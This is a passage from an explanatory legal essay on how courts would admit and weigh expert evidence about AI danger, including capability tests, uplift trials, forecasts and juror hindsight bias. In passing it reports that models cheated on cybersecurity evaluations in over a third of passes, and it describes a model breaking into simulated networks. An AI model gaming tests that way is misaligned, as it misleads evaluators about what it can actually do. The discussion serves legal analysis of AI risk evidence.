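Before a jury hears any of these tests and estimates, a judge has to let them in. Jurors can't always tell a sound expert from a confident one, so American federal judges screen expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Trial Magazine (2025) prints the current text. The side calling the expert has to show that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the fact-finder;
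- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This wording dates from a December 2023 amendment, which added that the side offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met, and tied the last requirement to the expert's *opinion* (Carlton Fields, *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*). Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh after hearing the expert.

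The committee's note also warns forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective, according to JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*. That warning is relevant to the testers in the hospital case, who relied partly on judgment in concluding that the model could disable hospital systems.

Even in a criminal trial, the judge applies the more-likely-than-not standard when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. The judge could therefore let the jury hear an expert whose method seems only slightly more likely than not to be reliable. The prosecutor would then have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt with evidence that barely met the standard for admission.

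To decide whether a method is reliable, federal judges start with questions that the U.S. Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The questions are a guide, and judges can weigh each one according to the subject.

| *Daubert* question | Capability evaluation | Uplift trial | Forecast of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it, and has anyone? | Yes, by rerunning it on the same model | Yes, but slowly and at some cost | Not within a useful time |
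| What is its error rate? | Partly known, if someone audits the runs | The trial's own statistics give a range | Unknown for rare disasters |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Sometimes only the developer's colleagues | Often, if it is published | Sometimes |
| Do standards control how people do it? | Few that all testers share | Yes, long-established ones | For collecting answers, but not for checking them |
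| Do specialists accept it? | Yes, for what the model did in the test | Yes, as a method | They disagree |

State courts don't all ask these questions. New York's courts still look mainly at whether a new scientific method is generally accepted, so an expert in a case under that state's AI law could face a different test from one in federal court.

### What would probably get in

The intrusion tests in the hospital case would have a good chance of being admitted, because a defence expert could repeat them with the same model, tools and instructions. Estimating their error rate requires checking the logs for cheating, which accounted for more than a third of the passes in Kouremetis's audit of cybersecurity tests. A tester who had checked the logs could tell the judge how many passes were legitimate, but one who offered only the raw score might not be allowed to testify about it.

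Peer review is poorly suited to this kind of evidence. A journal can take longer to publish a test than a developer takes to replace the model, so a judge who insisted on publication would exclude most of what is known about current models. Checks by independent testers would serve the same purpose as peer review.

A controlled trial of uplift should satisfy most judges as a method, because medical researchers have used random assignment and comparison groups for decades. The parties would more likely dispute whether the trial fits the case. RAND's trial of simulated attacks, for example, used 2025 models as chatbots, while the model in the case may be newer and able to work by itself. A judge could admit the trial but limit what the expert says about it. A defence expert could fairly testify that the Massachusetts biology trial found no significant benefit from AI, but not that AI gives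 beginners no benefit, because the data do not support that conclusion.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to get admitted, because nobody can check them before the trial. Forecasters may have excellent records on questions that resolved within a year, but that skill may not carry over to events that have never happened. When experts and superforecasters differ fivefold, as they did on engineered pathogens, it's hard to say that the field accepts either estimate.

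The prosecutor could still ask for smaller forecasts. A police analyst who estimates how many groups will try to extort money from hospitals next year can check the estimate against past years. That forecast might be admissible even if the same analyst's estimate of mass deaths was not.

Two of the toxic-exposure cases are weaker precedents for a forecaster than they seem. At Joseph Thorn's sentencing, where Rule 702 doesn't apply, Stephen Levin predicted disease among Thorn's asbestos workers. The Sixth Circuit accepted the groundwater model in *Sterling* in 1988, five years before *Daubert*.

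### From a test score to a disaster

An expert can draw too strong a conclusion even from reliable data. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, chemicals he had encountered at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given enormous doses. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions. It held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word.

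Suppose the prosecutor's tester wants to tell the jury the following:

1. The model broke into a simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts.
2. It could break into a real network that had similar weaknesses and nobody watching.
3. It would help an intruder disable a working hospital.
4. Its release added an average of one mass-death attack every 625 years.

The logs prove statement 1. To prove statement 2, the prosecutor needs someone who knows how real hospital networks compare with the simulated one. Statement 3 also depends on the hospital's staff and on what intruders could do without the model. Statement 4 requires every input in the worked estimate. A tester who went straight from statement 1 to statement 4 would have much the same problem as the experts in *Joiner* who relied on mouse studies.

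The prosecutor can close some of the gap by also calling a hospital network engineer, a doctor, and an analyst who studies criminal groups. A statistician could then multiply their figures together, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on the kinds of data that others in their field reasonably use. But if the 2% figure for attacks that cause mass death is a guess, the final figure is a guess too, and a judge might exclude it while admitting the other inputs.

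If an honest range for the risk is as wide as the worked estimate's range with linked errors, a judge could doubt that it would help a jury decide whether the risk was above 1 in 1,000.

Defence experts have to pass the same test. One who says that the danger was negligible because the safeguards worked 300 times has also claimed more than the data support.

### England, and a telephone on a Boeing 737

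English judges ask whether the jury needs expert help, whether the witness has the expertise, and whether the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. They have no equivalent of *Daubert*. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test. The government didn't legislate, but a practice direction for criminal courts now lists similar factors, including the quality of the data, how well the expert explains whether an inference is safe, the margin of uncertainty, and where the opinion lies in the range of expert views. An expert who gives a rough estimate and is candid about its limits can do fairly well on these factors. In the Squibb asbestos case, the Court of Appeal preferred a very rough estimate to none, though the issue was the fine, not guilt.

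An older English case shows how little evidence may be enough for a conviction. On 24 September 1998 Neil Whitehouse was writing a text message on a flight from Madrid to Manchester. According to The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999), the crew repeatedly told him to switch off his phone, and when one of them warned that it could interfere with the aircraft's systems, he replied "So what?" Prosecutors charged him with an act "likely to endanger" the aircraft. He gave no evidence and didn't dispute what had happened on board, so the only issue was the danger.

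Aviation experts told the jury that radio waves from Whitehouse's phone could have caused an explosion or affected the navigation systems (CBS News, 1999). The aviation regulator's head of avionic systems testified that the Boeing 737 had not been screened against interference from mobile phones (FlightGlobal). Whitehouse's lawyer argued that any interference would have lasted a few seconds and that the pilots could have corrected it, but the jury convicted his client. An industry source told The Independent that there was "no evidence at all" of phones causing problems with an aircraft's electronics.

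In *R v Whitehouse* (1999), the appeal judges held that "likely" meant a real risk, one that people should not ignore given how disastrous a crash would be. They found evidence of such a risk and dismissed the appeal. In *Gutierrez*, American military judges read "likely" much more strictly, holding that a 1-in-500 chance did not meet the standard.

The testimony about screening proved that the aircraft lacked a protection, but not how often a phone would disturb anything. The AI equivalent would be an expert testifying that nobody had tested the safeguards against a certain trick, which is useful but does not establish that the trick works. A federal judge applying *Daubert* would want to know whether anyone had tested the claim about phones. The regulator tested it in February 2000, after Whitehouse had lost his appeal. A minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 08 June 2000 vol 351 c312W*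 (2000) describes tests on two parked aircraft, in which phones near the flight deck or the avionics produced interference above certification levels. Whitehouse had been sitting over the wing fuel tanks, so the tests are better evidence that phones can cause interference than that using one from his seat was dangerous.

The prosecutor in an AI case has less excuse for waiting, because she can run the test before trial if she has the model.

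### The extinction testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, went to a jury in California in spring 2026. Musk claimed the company had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business. His only expert on the technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whose testimony OpenAI tried to block.

On 30 April, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. Musk's lawyer protested that these were scientifically accepted risks. She answered that Russell could testify "to the risks I've found credible" (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, 2026). Russell then told the jury about risks including cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend (eWeek's *Stuart Russell's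 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*). SecurityWeek reports that testimony still touched on Musk's fear that superhuman AI might kill everyone.

This ruling shouldn't count for much in an endangerment trial, though a defence lawyer would certainly cite it. The judge's main reason was relevance. She said that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. In the hospital case, the charge is about danger, so expert evidence of danger would be relevant. The judge's word "credible" suggests that she also considered how well supported the scenarios were, and an expert on catastrophe should expect the same scrutiny.

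She was more lenient about damages evidence. Musk's damages expert attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, and OpenAI asked her to exclude four of the expert's opinions. She described the claim as resting on "numbers out of the air", according to the headline of a March 2026 Financial Times report, but let the expert testify. Courts often accept rough figures for damages because, once a claimant has proved a wrong, it seems unfair to award nothing just because the amount is imprecise. An endangerment prosecutor can't rely on that reasoning, because the figure for the risk is part of proving that there was a wrong at all.

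### When a machine does the grading

Testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on those grades in testimony to show that the grading is reliable. That requirement doesn't apply when no expert testifies, so a technician could give the court a printout of the scores without knowing how the grader works.

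Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 to fill this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commenters thought was too broad. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The side offering such output would normally need an expert to explain it, but validation tests might be enough in exceptional cases.

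The committee then decided to consult technology specialists before sending the new draft out for comment. Any version is now at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward indefinitely shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

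If the redraft became law, it would probably not cover most of what the charged model produced. A log of the model breaking into a simulated network records what it did, and the prosecutor isn't offering it as an opinion. A simple program that checks whether the model found the right file would probably fall outside the rule too. The model's answer that it could disable a hospital would be different if the prosecutor used it as proof that it could. An AI grader's finding that an answer "would help an attacker" is the kind of opinion a security specialist gives, so the rule should cover it.

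The draft note would have judges ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. Even a small error rate can matter a great deal. Suppose a grader checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 would help an attacker. It catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 answers. Only 17% of the 595 flagged answers are dangerous. A prosecutor who told the jury about 595 dangerous answers would overstate the number almost sixfold, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time. Specialists could find the error by reading a random sample of the flagged answers.

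Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, with exceptions for those that deserve admission, as Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Bellin argues that nothing in the present rules squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

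### Finding experts and giving them access

No licence or degree certifies someone as an AI evaluator. Rule 702 accepts skill and experience as well as education, so someone who has spent years breaking into company networks with the owners' permission could qualify without a doctorate. Deciding where each witness's expertise stops is harder. The same witness would not be qualified to tell the jury how many patients would die from wrong doses.

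Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. A rival's employee might want the developer to lose, or might prefer a lenient standard because her own employer could be sued next. Judges usually let lawyers raise an expert's bias and payment on cross-examination rather than excluding the expert. MLex reports that the judge in the Musk case let jurors hear that Musk was a competitor with a financial motive for suing. Judges can also appoint a neutral expert, but few do.

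A second problem arises when rivals need to see the developer's secrets. Courts usually handle this with a protective order that lets named outside experts examine the model and its safeguards but bars competitors' staff. A protective order also works for secret test sets, which testers hide so that developers can't train models on them. Publishing the questions in court would ruin the test, but the defence needs to see them to judge whether the test was fair. The prosecutor's expert could also write new questions of the same kind for the trial and disclose those.

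In most such trials the developer already has the model and the prosecutor asks for it. The defence has trouble getting access when the defendant is a manager who has left the company, or when the argument concerns a rival's model. Federal rules let a defendant inspect test results and objects that the government holds, but not a model on another company's servers. The defendant would need a subpoena for that, and the company may have retired the version in question. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, aren't enough on their own, because the filters and instructions that came with them also affect what users could get.

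The draft note to Rule 707 would have judges consider whether the other side and independent evaluators have real access to the AI system that produced the evidence. The same concern applies to the model whose deployment is at issue. If the prosecutor's experts had six months to test it and the defence's experts had no access, a judge would have good reason to exclude the results or delay the trial.

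Some findings may be classified. Suppose that government testers found that the model could exploit an unrepaired flaw in a drug-dispensing system that military hospitals also use. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a federal judge can let the prosecutor substitute an unclassified summary if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If the summary disclosed only that the model "exploited a serious flaw", it might not meet that standard, because the defence would want to know whether instructions for exploiting the flaw were already online. If the government refuses to disclose more, the judge can exclude the evidence or dismiss the charge.

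### Questioning the testers

A defendant in an American criminal trial has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, which could keep out a government evaluation report if the people who ran the tests don't testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert told a jury about drug tests that another analyst had done. The U.S. Supreme Court held that passing on an absent analyst's testimonial statements (roughly, those made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution) violates this right, even if the expert is only explaining the basis of an opinion.

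Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without describing it to the jury. Most seem to think the expert may not. The committee has put off changing Rule 703 because the Supreme Court will probably settle the question.

A report that government testers write for the trial is plainly testimonial, but one they wrote before the release to advise the developer probably isn't. The earlier report is still hearsay. In a criminal case, the hearsay exception for official records lets the defendant use the findings of an official investigation against the government, but doesn't let the government use them against the defendant. The developer could therefore introduce a reassuring federal report without calling its authors, while the prosecutor would need live witnesses to introduce an alarming one.

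Calling the testers as witnesses may be awkward. One may have written the prompts, another built the simulated network, and a third decided how long the model could run. The defence would want to question whoever made the choices that affected the result, and some of them may have moved to jobs at AI companies. English law is less strict and lets an expert base an opinion on work that others prepared for the trial, unless the judge decides that the interests of justice require otherwise.

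The prosecutor's simplest answer is to have her own expert rerun the tests. An exact copy of a model can be put through the same test repeatedly, unlike a drug sample, which may have been used up. The expert can then testify about what she saw, and the defence can question her about every prompt.

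## How jurors and judges respond to contested risk

Once the judge has admitted the tests and the expert testimony, the jury or judge has to decide how dangerous the release was, knowing that no attack followed. But psychologists have mostly studied how people judge a risk after an accident. Their best-known finding is hindsight bias: people who know that an event happened tend to think it was more likely, or easier to foresee, than people who don't know.

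### After a flood

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Kneer and Skoczeń registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. In the first experiment, 169 people in the United States read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions since, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that a sudden storm flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children.

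The people who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely. The gap was 0.66 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who read about the deaths would give a higher probability than someone who didn't about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The gap was 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

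Kneer and Skoczeń's analysis suggests that the deaths made a flood seem more foreseeable, which made Ms Russel seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. But about two-thirds of the deaths' effect on punishment was direct, as if people wanted to punish her more severely simply because the workers had died.

To check whether the higher estimates were a mistake, the researchers showed another group both endings side by side. About four in five rated the two probabilities within five points of each other, so most people seem to agree, on reflection, that the ending should not change the risk. But only 49% chose the same punishment for both farmers.

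The flood story produced a larger hindsight effect than most studies find. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found an average *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Effects of this size are too small to support a lawyer's claim that hindsight makes a fair verdict impossible.

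### When nothing happened

An endangerment trial resembles the version of the story in which the river stayed low, because no harm occurred. The gap between the two versions may have arisen because the deaths raised people's estimates of the risk or because the safe ending lowered them. Only the second effect would help the developer in the hospital case. The flood experiment can't distinguish between the two effects because everyone knew how the story ended.

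In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer (2017) gave each of 671 people one of six dilemmas, such as whether a government should grow genetically modified corn that could prevent a famine but might cause allergies and damage food chains. Some participants did not know the outcome, and those who did were told to estimate the risk as if they didn't.

| What participants knew | Average estimate of the chance of harm | Share who judged the decision morally impermissible |
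|---|---|---|
| Harm occurred | 61.3% | 43% |
| Nothing about the outcome | 45.7% | 31% |
| No harm occurred | 28.5% | 19% |

Knowing that no harm had occurred lowered the average estimate by 17 points, slightly more than knowing that harm had occurred raised it. The pattern appeared in five of the six dilemmas.

This is good evidence that a safe outcome can make people underrate a risk, but a fall of 17 points is not always a mistake. Someone who thinks every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible should estimate the risk at 50%, then lower the estimate to 33% after one safe outcome. The participants' mistake was to let the outcome affect their estimates when the researchers had asked them to ignore it. For a catastrophe with a yearly chance well below 1%, one year without harm should hardly change the estimate. If jurors reacted to that year as people reacted to the corn, they would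 give the developer far too much credit.

Of the 671 participants, 397 said the main reason for their moral judgment was something other than weighing costs against benefits. The outcome changed their risk estimates too, but a lower estimate did not change their view of whether the decision was permissible. A juror in an endangerment trial can't separate the risk estimate from the judgment so easily, because estimating the risk is part of deciding guilt.

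Neither team tested jurors in an endangerment trial, with opposing experts and a legal threshold of risk. Their participants answered online, alone and within minutes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the size of hindsight bias depends on the type of outcome information, so results about accidents may not carry over fully to a year without an accident.

Jurors may also hesitate to convict because nobody was hurt. They often do not choose the sentence, but a juror who thinks prison would be absurd may look harder for reasons to doubt the risk.

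### Close calls that reassure

Evidence of a near miss could correct an underestimate of risk or make it worse. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that information about earlier near misses made people, even risk specialists, less likely to buy flood insurance.

A near miss can reassure people or alarm them, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when each happens. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". If a hurricane turns away from a town, the residents may see a disaster that did not happen and relax. If it drops a tree on an empty car, they may see a disaster that almost happened and take more care next time.

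The technician who disconnected an intruder from a hospital's network could appear in either kind of story. The prosecutor would do best to show the jury how few steps separated the intruder from the drug-dispensing system.

However, a near miss doesn't always reassure people. Dillon describes research on two hurricanes in 1996, which found no evidence that people in South Carolina ignored the second because the first had missed them. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that those who had had a close call on a farm tended to rate farm work as riskier. The survey can't show whether the close calls raised the ratings, since students who do the most dangerous jobs may have more close calls and also know more about the danger. Jurors would also hear about the near miss from witnesses, which may affect them differently from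 experiencing one themselves.

### Companies that did the sums

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, over severe burns suffered by passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), attributes the award partly to a company analysis that had compared the risk of fires with the cost of changing the design.

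Viscusi gave car-accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits were more likely to face punitive damages, and doing the analysis well did not protect them. Companies that had put a higher value on their customers' lives in the calculation tended to pay more, perhaps because jurors started from the larger figure. In a later experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi again found that mock jurors punished companies for this kind of analysis, but the size of the award depended on how the company's lawyers presented the analysis.

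MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody, given the public anger at Ford for rejecting an $11 safety change to its Pinto cars after a similar analysis. The jurors may have understood the arithmetic and objected to a company trading other people's lives for money. Lempert argued in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that related work by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie failed to make a case for reform. The experiments are also a limited guide here because each participant worked alone and judged written cases about injuries. A real jury in the hospital case would hear witnesses, argue for hours or days, and decide guilt when no one had been injured.

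Jurors may properly use the developer's risk analysis as evidence of what its managers knew. But if they punish a company for writing one, developers will have another reason not to look for dangers. The judge could warn jurors about this before they deliberate. The developer could also explain that it weighed the patients it would protect against those it would endanger, rather than revenue against patient safety, if its records support this.

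### Small numbers and rival experts

In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that mock jurors made especially large errors in applying negligence rules when the probability of harm was low and the possible loss was large. AI laws target this kind of risk. Jurors may treat a tiny risk as zero, or they may show what Viscusi calls the "zero-risk mentality" and treat any risk as unacceptable. A juror with that mentality could convict almost any developer of a powerful model.

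The way a probability is expressed also affects decisions. In an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused. The probability is the same, but 20 violent patients are easier to picture than a 20% chance.

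A prosecutor could accurately say that, in the worked estimate, the release raised the yearly risk of a mass-death attack by 40%, raised it by 0.16 percentage points, or added one attack every 625 years on average. Counting attacks over the same large number of years throughout is probably clearest. In 10,000 years like this one, attackers would carry out about 40 mass-death attacks without the model and 56 with it. If the law forbids adding more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack, the limit is 10 extra attacks, and jurors can see that 16 exceeds it. Because counts also make the deaths easier to picture, the judge should ask both sides to use the same format.

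The jury will usually hear conflicting estimates of the risk. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but did not help them recognize flawed testimony, as opposing experts are meant to do. General scepticism favours the defendant in a criminal trial, so the developer could gain a good deal from a credible expert who disagrees for poor reasons.

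The prosecutor's best response is to find exactly where the experts disagree. If they differ only about what attackers could do without the model, she can focus on evidence about attackers' existing tools. Jurors can assess that evidence more easily than they can choose between the experts' final risk estimates.

### Bayes' theorem in an English rape trial

English judges have resisted giving jurors a formula. In *R v Adams* (1996), the main evidence against Denis Adams, who was on trial for rape, was a DNA match. The prosecution put the chance that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million. But the victim had not picked Adams out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence called a statistician, who explained to the jury how to combine all this evidence with Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives:

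odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

As an illustration, a juror might start with odds of guilt of 1 to 200,000, because about that many other men could have committed the crime. She thinks the victim's failure to pick Adams out is nine times as likely if he is innocent, and the alibi twice as likely, so the odds fall to 1 to 3.6 million. If the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 200 million, the DNA match multiplies the odds by 200 million, to about 56 to 1 in favour of guilt. If the chance were 1 in 2 million, the odds would be 5 to 9, and Adams would be more likely innocent than guilty.

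The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly explained how jurors who did not want to use the theorem should weigh the evidence. It also objected to using the theorem at all, saying that it "plunges the jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". In its view, jurors should use common sense and discuss the evidence with one another. At the retrial, a questionnaire led jurors through the calculation, and they convicted Adams again. The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal but repeated its disapproval of the method.

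English courts still allow probabilities. In *R v Doheny*, also from 1996, the Court of Appeal suggested that judges express a DNA match probability as a number of people. The judge can tell jurors that perhaps four or five men in the country would match, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must use the other evidence to decide whether he left the DNA.

An endangerment trial differs from Adams's trial because the prosecution has to prove a risk. An expert who multiplies the number of attackers by their chance of success is estimating that risk, not telling jurors how to weigh a witness's testimony. A form on which jurors entered their own numbers for attackers, safeguards and deaths would be much closer to what the Court of Appeal condemned.

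A judge could still give jurors useful guidance without a formula. She could express the legal threshold as a count and explain which of the experts' assumptions put the risk above it. She could also remind jurors that a year without harm is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The jurors would then decide which assumptions they accepted.

### Whether judges do better

Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave a criminal negligence case to 84 German judges. Judges who learned what harm had followed thought it had been easier to foresee, and more often found the defendant negligent, than judges who did not. The judges had an average age of 31 and at most eight years of trial experience, so more experienced judges might do better.

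Knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable. But they suspect that the two groups understood the question differently, because those who knew the outcome probably had it in mind. The finding may therefore offer only limited support for prosecuting an endangerment charge, which need not specify one particular accident.

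Judges may handle small probabilities better than jurors. In Viscusi's comparison of state judges and mock jurors, the judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk and were less prone to the zero-risk mentality.

Judges usually have to give reasons. In the Squibb asbestos case, this allowed the Court of Appeal to see and correct the judge's mistake about the likelihood of disease. A jury that made the same mistake would normally announce only that the defendant was guilty. But twelve jurors may notice something that one judge misses, and it is partly for the public to decide how much danger it should tolerate.

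A developer that fears jurors' reaction to its internal documents may prefer to be tried by a judge. In an American federal court, it can give up its right to a jury only if the prosecutor and the judge agree.

### Which remedies would help

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies using the flood story. In one experiment, participants estimated the risk before learning the ending. In another, they read both possible endings before learning which had occurred. In a third, they read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The table shows the remaining gap, measured in Cohen's *d*, between people who read about the deaths and people who did not. A smaller gap means the remedy worked better.

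| Judgment | No remedy | Estimate first | Both endings | Expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | Not significant | 0.10, not significant |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | Not significant | 0.28, not significant |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Asking for an estimate first did little, although it worked somewhat better in a second story about a speeding driver. It would also be difficult in court, because jurors in the hospital case would probably know before the trial that no such disaster had happened.

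Hiding the outcome from jurors would be better still if it were possible. American lawyers have discussed splitting accident trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. But in an endangerment trial, jurors could guess the outcome from the charge, because a prosecutor would probably have charged manslaughter if patients had died. The developer could also fairly object to hiding its clean record where the legal test is actual risk, because that record is some evidence, however weak, of how high the risk was.

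It is easier to keep the outcome from an expert. Palo Alto University describes a proposal to give expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. In the hospital case, a specialist could assess the test results and safeguards without learning which company built the model or how long it had been public, although a famous model would be hard to disguise.

Considering both endings worked much better than estimating first. Warning people about hindsight bias does not prevent it, and neither does telling them to think hard, because the bias comes partly from the effort to explain what happened. People have to think about how things could have turned out differently. In the hospital case, that means imagining a successful attack, which the prosecutor will encourage anyway. A vivid enough story could make jurors overestimate the risk. The judge could reduce that danger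 by asking them to consider both how an attack might have succeeded and where it would probably have failed.

The expert's figure brought the two groups' probability estimates closest together, but more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above 5%, so they agreed with each other more than with the expert. The expert was also unopposed. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose such experts carefully because their figures have so much influence.

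A court-appointed expert could give a figure that neither side had paid for. This would work well if specialists broadly agreed. If their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, a single number would hide the disagreement, and jurors might treat it as the answer. In that case, the expert should explain which assumptions lead to which estimate. English criminal courts can order the two sides' experts to meet and list where they agree and disagree, which might make a court-appointed expert unnecessary.

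Jurors who dislike how the company behaved may overestimate the danger. Separate verdict questions would address this by having the jury first decide whether the release created a risk above the threshold, and only then consider what the managers knew and whether the benefits justified the risk. American judges often put separate questions to juries in civil trials, but they are wary of doing so in criminal ones, partly because a series of questions can lead jurors towards a conviction.

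In Viscusi's 2002 article, mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions meant to produce economically efficient damages. Answering questions in a fixed order is easier than applying an economic rule, but jurors who had already read the managers' emails might still find it hard to ignore them. The judge could hold back the emails until the jury had answered the first question, so that jurors estimated the danger from the tests and the experts alone.

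## Proving a probability beyond reasonable doubt

Jurors can be sure of a small risk. If the revolver had one round in 500 chambers, jurors who believed the witnesses could be certain that the chance of a shot was 0.2%. A large risk can be harder to prove. Suppose a witness who had been drinking thinks he saw someone put five rounds into a six-chamber revolver. If he is right, the risk was about 83%, but jurors may reasonably doubt that the gun held any rounds.

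### Detaining people who are "likely" to offend

American juries already decide whether a probability has been proved beyond reasonable doubt. Some states detain people indefinitely because they may commit more sexual offences. Under the Washington statute quoted in *In re the Detention of Brooks*, the fact-finder must find beyond reasonable doubt that a mental abnormality or personality disorder makes the person "likely to engage in predatory acts of sexual violence". The state has to prove that he is likely to offend, not that he will. The Kansas Court of Appeals held in *In re Care & Treatment of Ward* that the word "likely" in a similar law does not lower the state's burden of proof below what the US Constitution requires.

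Judges sometimes confuse how likely a future crime is with how sure the court must be of that likelihood. In *Garcetti v. Superior Court*, a California trial judge had ruled that detaining someone on statistical predictions was unconstitutional because the standard at trial was proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Kansas, appeal judges overturned Darwin Williams's detention because tests that put his chance of reoffending at 29% to 40% suggested "only a possibility" that he would. Both rulings applied the standard of proof to the future crime, but a jury can be sure that someone has a 35% chance of reoffending. Whether 35% counts as "likely" depends on what the statute means by the word, which was the issue in California's *People v. Roberge*. The Kansas Supreme Court's later decision in Williams's case, *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Darwin C. Williams*, explained that appeal judges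 may not reweigh such evidence. They ask only whether a reasonable fact-finder could have found that the state had met its burden.

If "dangerous" can mean a 1% risk, the state can easily meet almost any standard of proof. In an abstract that Blackman (2012) reproduces in *From Fredrick Vars*, the law professor Fredrick Vars asks whether a 1% chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence that someone is dangerous. He argues that the Constitution requires courts to consider the standard of proof and the definition of danger together. Jurors deciding whether someone is dangerous have sometimes treated a chance as low as 1% as "likely".

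### The calculation for the hospital case

Suppose the law forbids adding more than 0.001 mass-death attacks a year. The worked estimate for the hospital case was 0.0016, and the prosecutor's expert is 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten of that, between 0.00016 and 0.016. The expert describes this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. This distribution suits estimates made by multiplication, where an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

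On a bell curve, 90% of the values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. One standard deviation is therefore:

ln(10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40
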